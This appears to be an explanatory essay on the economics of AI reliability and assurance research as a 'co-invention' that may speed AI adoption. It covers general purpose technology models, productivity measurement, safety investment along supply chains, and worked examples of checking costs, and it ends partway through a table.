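# Reliability and assurance research as a co-invention: does it speed the spread of AI?

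## The question and the terms it uses

Reliability and assurance research studies how to make AI systems behave correctly and how to produce evidence that they do. It includes testing, mathematical proof, monitoring and outside audit. It is usually discussed as a branch of safety, but it may also matter for economics. A firm that cannot tell how often a system will fail has a good reason not to use it, and research that shows how often it will fail removes that reason. Economists use the word co-invention for the further invention that adapts a new technology to particular jobs. It is an open question whether reliability and assurance research is a co-invention for AI, and whether the wider use it might bring is worth the risk.

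Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent, meaning a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. The agent can process refunds, and in a trial it gets nine in ten right. The retailer still has a clerk approve every refund, because nobody at the firm can say whether that rate will hold next month, which requests the agent will get wrong, or how large the worst mistake will be. The firm therefore saves very little labour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. *READY or Not* (2026) considers an agent that is right four times in five, and emphasises whether a firm can identify the wrong 20% and send it to a person, and what that review costs.

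Some firms do hold AI back in this way, though named cases are few and messy. CNBC reported, from internal documents, that after a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, a senior executive told staff the company had not yet settled its safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents this account alongside Amazon's reply, which says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code, and denies that the company brought in new approval rules. Survey evidence is broader but weak. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future.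 The respondents were self-selected readers and panel members of a technology publication, so the figure shows little more than that the practice is common among interested firms.

### The economists' terms

A general purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes further invention in those sectors more productive. Electricity is the usual example. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

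The word co-invention comes from work on business computing. Greenstein and Bresnahan (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, observed that technical progress alone rarely makes an invention economically important. Users make the invention valuable through their experiments and discoveries, and this work can be uncertain enough to hold the technology back. Factory owners were co-inventing when they rearranged their buildings around production lines to suit electric power.

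Greenstein and Bresnahan had users in mind as the co-inventors, but much of the assurance work on AI is done by university groups, testing firms and AI developers. To cover that work, the term has to include invention by or *for* users that makes an existing technology work in a particular use. But a developer that tests its own model before selling it is arguably just finishing the original invention, and if everything that improves a product counts as co-invention, the term is too broad to explain anything with.

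Innovational complementarity means that improving a core technology raises the return to invention in the sectors that use it, and that invention in those sectors raises the return to improving the core technology. A better language model makes it more worthwhile to build a note-taking tool for hospitals, and a large market for such tools makes it more worthwhile to improve the model. Economists' formal model of these effects builds on the simpler idea that two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of adding more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value.

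### From invention to diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes four steps that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the language model underlying the retailer's agent. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as the refund agent. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through an economy. A product can be on sale everywhere and still diffuse slowly, because people have to change how they work before they get much from it.

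Official statistics measure adoption roughly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 25.0% of businesses with employees had used AI in some business function in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey's wording changed between those dates. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that in October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI, to comply with an executive order. The last survey under the old wording gave 24.6%, so the change seems to have had little effect on the result. Finland's figure is far higher, at 55% of enterprises in 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

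Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whom a survey asks and what it counts as use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

All of these measure the effect of assurance poorly. The retailer whose clerk approves every refund counts as a user of AI in each of them, and would still count as one if nobody approved the refunds. A European Commission poll of small and mid-sized EU firms comes closer. It covered their use of AI and "algorithmic management", software that helps to organise work and sometimes contains AI. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the firms used such tools, and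 that they described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. If assurance has a large effect on adoption, it should show up in how much work firms hand over, probably more than in how many firms say they use AI.

### Reliability, robustness, verification, assurance

Reliability is how consistently a system behaves correctly across repeated runs, changed conditions and time. A refund agent that approves a valid claim on Monday and rejects the identical claim on Tuesday is unreliable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. It uses nearly the same definition and finds that reliability is the top development challenge.

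Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety, which they define narrowly as a limit on how bad the failures are. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

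The formula can give different scores to two agents with the same accuracy. If both are right 80% of the time, one might handle every domestic refund correctly and get every foreign-currency refund wrong, with foreign currency making up a fifth of the work. Its consistency is 1. The other might have a one-in-five chance of failing on any request, which gives a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The retailer can let the first agent handle domestic refunds alone, but a clerk has to check everything the second does. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

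Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. An agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" lacks it. Rabanser and colleagues score it as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. They leave out deliberate attacks, though an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email also lacks robustness. Oddly, most of the models they tested coped well with broken tools and failed connections, but many still had trouble with rephrased requests.

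Verification means establishing that an output or a system meets a stated requirement, by inspection, test or proof. Examples include the clerk comparing a refund with the order record and a computer checking a proof that a program meets its specification. The value of verification depends on the quality of the requirement and the test. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in validation the tool got credit for flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

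Assurance is evidence, often from a third party, that gives *others* justified confidence in a system's behaviour. An airline that buys a certified aircraft relies on the certificate and does not repeat the tests. When a clerk checks a refund, only the clerk gains confidence, and the next refund needs its own check. Assurance may serve thousands of firms at once, so an economist would look for a large effect on diffusion from assurance rather than from individual checks.

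### The positions people take

In February 2026, a Canadian member of Parliament asked Anthony Aguirre which guardrails the country needed at a time when industry and government wanted faster commercialisation of AI. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He called the supposed tension between safety and adoption an industry talking point and said, "I think these are actually the same thing" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He argued that distrust of AI systems is the primary barrier to their adoption, and that people distrust them because developers build one system to do everything. In his view, developers should instead build tools for stated purposes and prove them to an independent authority before sale, as drug companies must.

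Aguirre offered the committee no figures, and it is doubtful that distrust is the primary obstacle. In the European poll, half the firms named high investment costs as a barrier, 49% legal uncertainty and 48% a lack of expertise, while 49% said they did not trust AI with decisions about staff. Distrust looks like one obstacle among several of similar size (although outside testing might ease the legal uncertainty too). Aguirre also limited his claim to purpose-built tools, and in the same session he asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can show that it is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who testified beside him, doubted that anyone could show this for the most advanced systems. He told the committee that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." If Krueger is right, no amount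 of testing with current methods can provide assurance for those systems.

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics, reach a conclusion close to Aguirre's, but they focus on economic development. They write that governments in poorer countries face a "false dichotomy" between encouraging AI and regulating it, because use depends on trust, and trust depends on safeguards suited to each country, such as tests of how safely a model behaves in local languages. Their case covers much more than assurance research, including laws, agencies and trained staff, so even if they are right, it would be hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the research.

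The opposite worry is that safety work raises total risk because it speeds AI up more than it makes AI safer. Rabanser and colleagues concede a mild form of this worry when they say that people could use their metrics to justify deploying a system too early.

### Three questions and three tests

People who hold these positions talk past one another partly because they are answering different questions. One question is whether assurance research raises adoption at all, and there is some reason to expect that it does. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scoring, and reports that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. It gives safety as a major reason, because nobody can foresee in testing every condition a complex model will meet. Regulators enforce part of that caution,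 so assurance might raise adoption as much by helping systems get regulatory approval as by increasing trust in them.

Another question is whether faster adoption is the main effect. Assurance can also make existing uses safer without adding new ones. AI coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable, because a programmer reviews what they write. Assurance research can also lower adoption when it works as intended, since a test that exposes a serious fault may stop a launch.

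A further question is whether the effect is good once the risk is counted. A change that halves the failure rate per use but triples the number of uses results in 50% more failures, to weigh against the benefits of the extra use.

For the claim that assurance is a co-invention, and not merely a good thing to have, the evidence should pass three tests:

1. Timing: people develop the assurance for particular uses, after the core invention exists.
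2. Price: adoption rises when assurance gets cheaper while capability stays fixed.
3. Growth: the payoff to assurance grows as capability grows.

The early evidence on timing is mixed. *Measuring Agents in Production* finds that practitioners deal with unreliability mainly through the design of the system around the model, which is co-invention in almost the 1996 sense. Seventy per cent rely on prompting off-the-shelf models, and 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. But Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models. That improvement is part of the core invention, and they suspect that developers trained for it on purpose.

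The price test is the hardest to run. The rise in the Census figures cannot satisfy it, because AI models also became more capable over the same year. A clean study would compare people who have the same model, some with a certificate or proof and some without.

One objection to the growth test is that a good enough model needs no assurance, which would make capability and assurance substitutes. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Greater capability had therefore not solved the reliability problem, at least on the two benchmarks they used, though this does not show that solving it had become more valuable. The retailer example suggests that the value of assurance could rise and then fall as the agent improves. When the agent gets one refund in ten right, knowing which one is right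 saves the clerk very little work. At nine in ten, knowing which ones are right frees most of the clerk's day. At 999 in a thousand, the retailer may let the agent run and accept the errors, which makes assurance less valuable again, unless by then the firm has given the agent work in which a single error costs far more than a refund.

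## Why a general purpose technology needs further invention: the economic models

The refund agent example leaves it unclear whether a better AI model makes assurance more or less valuable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, built a model that makes the question precise. They wanted to explain how a few inventions, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, can drive growth for decades, and why markets exploit them more slowly than they could. Economists still disagree about whether AI is a general purpose technology. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, assume that it is but call the question open.

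### One producer and many users

The model has one producer of a core technology and many sectors that use it. For AI, the producer might be the developer of a language model, and the sectors might be retail, medicine and law. The producer chooses the technology's quality, *z*, and its price, *w*. Each sector chooses its own technological level, *T*, which covers whatever it invents to use the core technology. For the online retailer, *z* is the quality of the language model and *T* is the quality of the refund software built around it.

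A using sector's payoff is

*π*(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*)

where *π* is what the sector earns after paying for the core technology, and *C*(*T*) is the research cost of reaching level *T*. Earnings rise with *z* and *T* and fall with *w*. The producer's payoff is

(*w* − *c*) × *X* − *G*(*z*)

where *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit, *X* is the number of units that all the sectors buy, and *G*(*z*) is the research cost of reaching quality *z*.

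Innovational complementarity is the assumption that

∂²*π*/∂*z*∂*T* > 0

This expression, a cross-partial derivative, measures how the gain from a little more *T* changes when *z* rises. Suppose one round of improvements to the refund software earns the retailer €1 million a year with today's language model. If the same round would earn €1.5 million with a better model, the derivative is positive and *T* and *z* are complements. If it would earn only €500,000, because the better model makes most of the improvements unnecessary, they are substitutes.

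A positive derivative creates a feedback loop through demand. The sectors' inventions raise the producer's sales, higher sales give the producer a reason to improve quality again, and sectors that had not bought before start to buy.

### Why both sides invent too little

The loop runs more slowly than it should because of two externalities, which are effects on others that the person deciding has no reason to count. One is vertical, between the producer and its users. The producer recovers its research costs only if it charges more than *c*, but this takes some of the return on the users' inventions. Users have the right incentive when the price is *c*, but the producer then has none. Charging every user the most it would pay would give the producer the right incentive but leave users with none. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that no pricing rule gives both the right incentive.

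Complementarity makes the loss larger. In an invented example, a producer and one using sector spend *z*² and *T*² on research to reach levels *z* and *T*. Together they create a value of 4*z* + 4*T* + *zT*, which they split evenly. The term *zT* is the complementarity. If each maximises its own half of the value minus its own research spending, both choose a level of 4/3. Their joint gain is greatest when both choose 4, which is three times as high. Without *zT*, the levels would be 1 and 2, so the joint optimum would be only twice as high. Each side does too little research because it ignores the half of the value that goes to the other, and this lowers the return on the other's research.

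The horizontal externality is between users of the same technology. A hospital group that builds a good diagnostic tool buys more access to the language model, which gives the developer more reason to improve it, and a retailer using the same model benefits from the improvement. The hospital group has no reason to consider the retailer's gain. One very demanding customer can therefore greatly benefit other users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what anyone could then make.

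Invention also comes too late. In a version of the model where the two sides take turns, if neither can foresee what the other will build, they move in smaller steps and end at a lower level. Makers of personal computers could design part of their next machine from what they knew about Intel's next processor, but they had to wait for the chip to design the rest. A retailer whose supplier changes its language model without notice is even worse off, because it has to repeat tests it designed around the old model.

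The "too little, too late" result needs one further assumption, that the producer's gain from higher quality is no larger than the users' combined gain. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think this is more likely but admit that the producer's gain could be larger.

### Where assurance fits

A test made for one sector is part of *T*. If the retailer collects 5,000 past refund requests with the correct decisions and tests every new version of its agent on them, it is co-inventing in the ordinary sense. The model implies that the retailer will do somewhat too little of this, because part of the gain goes to the AI developer through higher sales and part to other sectors. But the retailer keeps much of the benefit, so the shortfall should be moderate.

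A general method, such as a training technique that makes any language model less sensitive to rephrased requests, behaves more like *z*, an input that every sector shares. Suppose it costs €5 million to develop and is worth €1 million to each of 20 sectors. No sector would pay for it alone, and an inventor who could collect a fifth of the €20 million total benefit would get only €4 million, so would not develop it either. A developer that builds the technique into its own model can recover some of the cost through the model's price, but a university group that publishes it recovers nothing from sales. Underinvestment should therefore be worst for the methods with the most uses, unless somebody pays for them in another way.

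General methods have a further handicap, which Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, describes with a short formula. The expected return to inventing something, A, that may later combine with another invention, B, is

*V*(A) + *s* × *k* × *V*(A, B) − *r*

Here *V*(A) is what A earns by itself, *V*(A, B) is the extra value of combining A with B, *s* is the share of that value that goes to A's inventor, *k* is the inventor's estimate of the chance that a suitable B exists and can be found, and *r* is the research cost. A robustness technique earns almost nothing without a system to make robust, so *V*(A) is close to zero and the incentive to invent it comes almost entirely from the middle term. Suppose the combination is worth 100, the share is 0.3 and the research costs 10. At *k* = 0.2, the technique would bring in 6 and is not worth inventing. Once B is on the market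 and *k* rises to 0.8, it would bring in 24, which is more than the research cost. If assurance is a co-invention, most of it should appear after the systems it is for, and the economy will do without it in the meantime.

The argument so far assumes that the cross-partial derivative is positive, but for assurance the sign is in doubt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect a positive sign. It orders tasks from easy to hard. A firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than a human wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than some budget. More computing power lowers the cost of automating. The cost of checking depends on the checker's wage and experience and on how long an error takes to show up, and more computing power improves none of these.

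Suppose that firms can afford to check the easiest 40% of tasks. If AI can cheaply do the easiest 50%, then 10% of all tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. If AI can cheaply do the easiest 90%, that share rises to 50%, and making checking cheaper is worth much more. That conclusion depends on AI doing little to make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues consider letting AI check AI, but they add a large penalty for blind spots that the two systems share, and they assume the size of that penalty rather than measuring it. The argument is much weaker for work that a computer can check in seconds, such as a formal proof.

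Their model also differs from the retailer example in that better checking need not increase adoption. Firms already use AI on tasks they cannot check, because they keep the savings while much of the harm falls on others, so better checking may only make that existing use safer. If a regulator or an insurer caps the total harm, however, better checking lets firms use more AI. In the model, harm is proportional to the amount of AI work multiplied by the share that is unchecked, so halving the unchecked share under a fixed cap lets firms deploy twice as much AI with the same total harm.

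### The productivity J-curve

Co-invention costs money before it earns any, and official statistics measure both stages badly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives the example of a company that reorganises around machine learning. Its staff write ordering software, change how they hire and teach customers to buy online. Meanwhile they produce fewer goods, and the accounts do not record what they have built as an asset, so the company seems to have become less productive. Later the new processes bring in sales, but the accounts show no investment behind them, so the company seems more productive than it is. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

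For one type of capital, true productivity growth minus measured growth is

(*m* − 1) × *v* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ)

The multiplier *m* is the stock market value per dollar of visible investment, and it also reflects the hidden spending that accompanies that investment. Visible investment as a share of output is *v*, the growth rate of investment is *g*ᵢ, and the growth rate of the capital stock is *g*ₖ. If *m* = 3 and *v* = 2%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points in a boom when investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%. When investment levels off while the stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.4 points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

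The effect may be large. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The method relies on share prices, so it can overstate hidden capital if investors value a technology company highly because it faces little competition or because they are too optimistic.

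Spending on assurance fits this pattern. When the retailer's clerks label old refund requests and its engineers build monitoring tools, their work produces nothing that appears in the statistics. A fall in measured productivity soon after a firm starts to invest in assurance is therefore weak evidence that the investment was a mistake, but a real mistake would look the same for several years. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on electronic medical records in which costs fell after a few years at hospitals in cities with many health IT workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. The statistics also omit some of the benefit of assurance, because preventing a harm does not count as output.

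### Who pays for safety along the supply chain

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg have nothing to say about accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds them to a market in which one provider sells access to a language model and several firms compete using it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents and the provider does not. An agency's cost per unit sold is

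*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*

where *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, *b* is the size of the avoidable part, *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* is how quickly errors fall as data grows. *N* combines the agency's own data with the provider's, which counts for less because it is less relevant to travel. The provider invests first, then each agency bargains with it over the access fee, and then the agencies collect data of their own and compete for customers.

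Each agency aims for a certain total and adds whatever the provider's data doesn't cover. If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider's data is worth 80, the agency adds 20.

Competition raises the target because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to one firm as to the industry, according to the formulas. If *β* is 1, the firm then aims for about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. Adding competitors does not always improve safety, because each new rival also reduces the other firms' profits, and total investment can fall until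 there are enough customers to make a large investment by the provider worthwhile.

The provider's data helps every agency, but like anyone who supplies a shared input, the provider earns only what it can bargain from each one. If it gets half of each agency's gain, and its effective contribution grows with the square root of the data it collects, it will collect about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies still add their own data, they make up the difference and the chatbots end up just as safe, but the industry pays more because every agency does work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

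Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers safety in this market. A strict standard does cut profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including that harm, as an appendix does, can surprisingly lower the best level of safety investment. Safer chatbots make the service cheaper, so people buy more of it, and every extra sale brings some risk that no amount of training data removes. If that remaining risk is large enough, the extra sales do more harm than the training prevents.

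An earlier model has less reassuring results about standards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general developer, who moves first, and a specialist, who adapts the system for one use. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each pays a cost equal to a constant times the square of its own contribution. The table applies the paper's formulas with every constant set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

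| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe, because the developer and the specialist would have reached 0.50 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops contributing, and the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor has this effect however the two share the revenue, provided that each gets some of it. Floors on both avoid the problem and can leave both better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

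Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's squared costs and its lack of competition and bargaining over fees. In Tsoy's market, each extra unit of data costs the same, so firms make up for a lazy provider without any rule, and a weak floor changes nothing. With squared costs, the specialist adds a fixed amount whatever the developer has done, and only a floor makes the specialist compensate. Timing also matters. Tsoy's provider bargains after investing, so it gets a lower fee if it skimps, whereas the developer in the earlier model has already secured its share when it invests.

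It is hard to say which assumptions are closer to the truth. Another thousand examples of toxic text may well cost as much as the last thousand, which supports Tsoy's assumptions. But those of Laufer and colleagues seem closer for rare failures in an already reliable system, which probably get harder and harder to find.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. The finding that competition encourages safety should not be applied to a disaster that would cost more than the firm is worth, because the firm could not pay the full cost and would have less reason to prevent it.

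Both models also assume that everyone in the market knows how safe the product is. The agencies know what the provider's training has achieved before they agree a fee, and the specialist's revenue rises with the actual level of safety. The models therefore describe research that improves reliability. A certificate would have no value in either model, because buyers would already know what it certified.

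## How reliability and checking costs enter the decision to adopt

Unlike the buyers in Tsoy's model, most firms considering an AI system do not know how often it will be wrong on their own work. Their gain from finding out, or from catching the errors one by one, depends on how accurate the system already is. The refund example suggested that this gain rises with accuracy and then falls, and simple arithmetic shows where it peaks.

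### One task, with and without a check

An accounting firm is considering an AI agent that prepares tax returns. A correct return saves the firm €100 of staff time. An uncaught error costs it €1,000 in penalties and compensation. An accountant can check a return for €20 and will catch 90% of errors. When the accountant finds an error, the firm discards the return and has a person prepare it instead, so the agent's work on that return saves nothing.

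If *p* is the share of returns the agent gets right, the average gain per return without checks is

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above about 91%. With checks, only a tenth of the errors get through, and the average gain is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 20

which is positive from 60%. Each check saves 900(1 − *p*) in avoided losses on average and costs €20, so above about 98% it is no longer worth making.

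| Accuracy | Gain without checks (€) | Gain with checks (€) | What the option to check adds (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −450 | −20 | 0 |
| 60% | −340 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −120 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | −10 | 60 | 60 |
| 95% | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| 98% | 78 | 76 | 0 |

The last column shows the value of the option to check, which is the firm's best payoff when it can check minus its best payoff when it can't. Not using the agent has a payoff of zero. Between 60% and 91% accuracy, each extra percentage point raises this value by €2, so checking and capability are complements. Between 91% and 98%, each extra point lowers it by €9, so they are substitutes. The cross-partial derivative, whose sign was in doubt for assurance, is therefore positive for a mediocre agent and negative for a good one.

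Checking leads the firm to adopt the agent only when accuracy is in the lower range. At 80% accuracy, the firm uses the agent because it can check the results. At 95%, it would use the agent even without checking, but checking makes that use safer.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) uses much the same formula for the payoff from an agent, but separates the benefits of better reliability. An extra percentage point of accuracy without checks is worth €11 to the accounting firm, €1 from more correct returns and €10 from fewer errors. Any time the firm saves on oversight as the agent improves is an additional benefit.

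### Higher stakes and better checks

If an undetected error costs €10,000, every threshold rises. Using the agent with checks is now profitable if it is right at least about 93% of the time, and using it without checks is profitable from 99%. Checking remains worthwhile up to 99.8%. An agent that is right 95% of the time earns the firm €25 per return with checks and loses it €405 without them. At the lower stakes, the firm would have used this agent even if it could not check its work, so the higher stakes make checking a complement to the agent again. A firm that gives a better agent more consequential work may therefore need assurance as much as it did before.

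Research can make a check cheaper or more thorough, and the two have different effects. At the original stakes, cutting the cost of a check from €20 to €5 makes it worthwhile to use the AI with checking once its reliability reaches about 53%, and checking stays worthwhile up to 99.4%. Raising the share of errors caught from 90% to 99%, with the cost still at €20, lowers the starting point to 27% but hardly changes the reliability above which checking stops being worthwhile. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives similar rules for people deciding whether to ignore, check or trust a research paper. For a perfect check, the lower threshold is the cost of checking divided by the value of a correct result, which would be 20% for the tax returns. If checking costs too much, the best choice is always to ignore or trust. In the tax example this happens above about €82.

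The effort needed to check AI output varies greatly between kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this effort limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. Copying figures from a document into a form takes much longer than comparing the two afterwards, so a tool that does the copying can save time even when a person reviews everything. When the work is mostly judgement, the reviewer has to think the case through again, so the tool saves little time. The paper recommends that buyers ask vendors whether a system can signal when it is wrong and whether its citations can be traced, since few pilots report either.

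Checking costs may also affect which products firms buy. AI agents make it cheaper to assemble a service from several suppliers' components, which should favour small specialists. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that this advantage shrinks when the buyer cannot cheaply verify and defend the combined output. It also proposes that evaluation tools would restore the advantage where the difficulty exists only because nobody has built them. That would make the tools a co-invention, but the paper presents this as a proposition to test.

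### Better agents and undetected errors

In the example, a more accurate agent can leave more errors undetected. At 97% accuracy the firm checks every return, and 0.3% go out with an undetected error. At 98% it stops checking, and 2% go out with one. The firm is right to stop, because the checks would cost more than they save. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar sudden changes in a more general model and argues that they come from the cost of verification itself and do not depend on the exact formulas.

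People can also shorten their checks instead of dropping them. Suppose every ten minutes of checking catches half of the remaining errors. If the agent's error rate halves, an accountant can check for ten minutes less and let through as many errors as before. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that, until the agent is good enough to use unchecked, better models will save time for workers who judge its error rate correctly but will not reduce the errors that escape. Sources, tests and other aids to verification should reduce both checking time and escaped errors, which is a good reason to treat research on checking as more than a stopgap until better models arrive. The prediction assumes, however, that workers take the whole improvement as saved time.

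*Counting the Bandages* also points out that users have to estimate the error rate by auditing the AI's work. To stop checking, the accounting firm needs to know that the rate is below about 2.2%. It can be reasonably confident of this after about 134 correct returns in a row, since a run that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were 2.2%. When an error costs €10,000, the firm needs a run of about 1,350. The audits must also be more thorough than ordinary checks, which miss one error in ten. A testing company could do the audits once for many accounting firms, if their clients were similar enough for the result to apply to them all.

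### Long tasks

A tax return may take an agent 20 steps, such as finding a payslip, reading a figure and choosing the right allowance. If any wrong step makes the return wrong and the steps fail independently, the chance of a correct return is the success rate per step raised to the twentieth power.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Does not use the agent |
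| 99% | 82% | Uses it and checks every return |
| 99.9% | 98% | Uses it without checks |

Differences in reliability that look negligible in a test of single steps can thus determine whether a firm adopts an agent. Checks along the way can make up for a weak agent. If an automatic test after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent then corrects them, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the chance of a correct return rises from 36% to 90%.

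But steps probably don't fail independently. An agent may succeed on 95% of steps because it completely misunderstands 5% of clients and gets everything right for the others. In that case 95% of returns are correct, not 36%. Agents also sometimes notice and fix mistakes, which again makes the calculation too pessimistic. The calculation is too optimistic if the success rate comes from short tests and the agent does worse as the task gets longer. It shows why per-step reliability matters, but a firm that wants to know how many returns will be right should test whole returns.

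### Reliability that users cannot see

Errors may also cluster in certain kinds of work, as they did for the refund agent that failed only on foreign currency. Suppose the tax agent gets 99% of returns right for ordinary employees, who make up four fifths of the clients, and 54% right for clients with foreign income. Its average accuracy is 90%, so using it without checks loses €10 a return. A firm that knows this can give the agent the ordinary returns and leave the others to its staff, gaining an average of €71 per client, compared with €60 if it checks everything.

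In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) builds an economic model of "jagged" AI, which answers one question correctly and gets a similar one badly wrong. Gans compares such a system to a bridge whose pylons are things the AI knows and whose planks are its guesses. The planks are firm over short spans but sag dangerously over long ones, meaning that guesses are less reliable the further they are from what the AI knows.

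Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who needs an average below 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though an engineer who measured each span once would report 5. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every topic equal weight can make an AI system look more reliable than its users find it. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres and make the bridge safer overall, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

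The full model places tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, with an expected squared error, *σ*², that is largest in the middle of a gap. A user's payoff from relying on the AI for one task is

1 − *σ*²/*q*

where *q* is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is high when little is at stake or when answers are easy to verify. Doing without the AI pays zero. If the known points lie at random with an average density *λ*, the average gap is 1/*λ*, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/*λ*, because long gaps contain more tasks. This doubles the expected error to 1/(3*λ*). A "blind" user, who cannot see *σ*² for the task at hand, should therefore adopt only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*). Gans defines *R* as 3*λq*, so the blind-adoption threshold is *R* = 1.

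Gans's calibrated user sees the expected error before each task and uses the AI only when doing so is worthwhile. The table uses the model's formulas to compare the two users, on a scale where answering every task perfectly is worth 1.

| *R* | Blind user relies on AI for | Blind payoff | Calibrated user relies on AI for | Calibrated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
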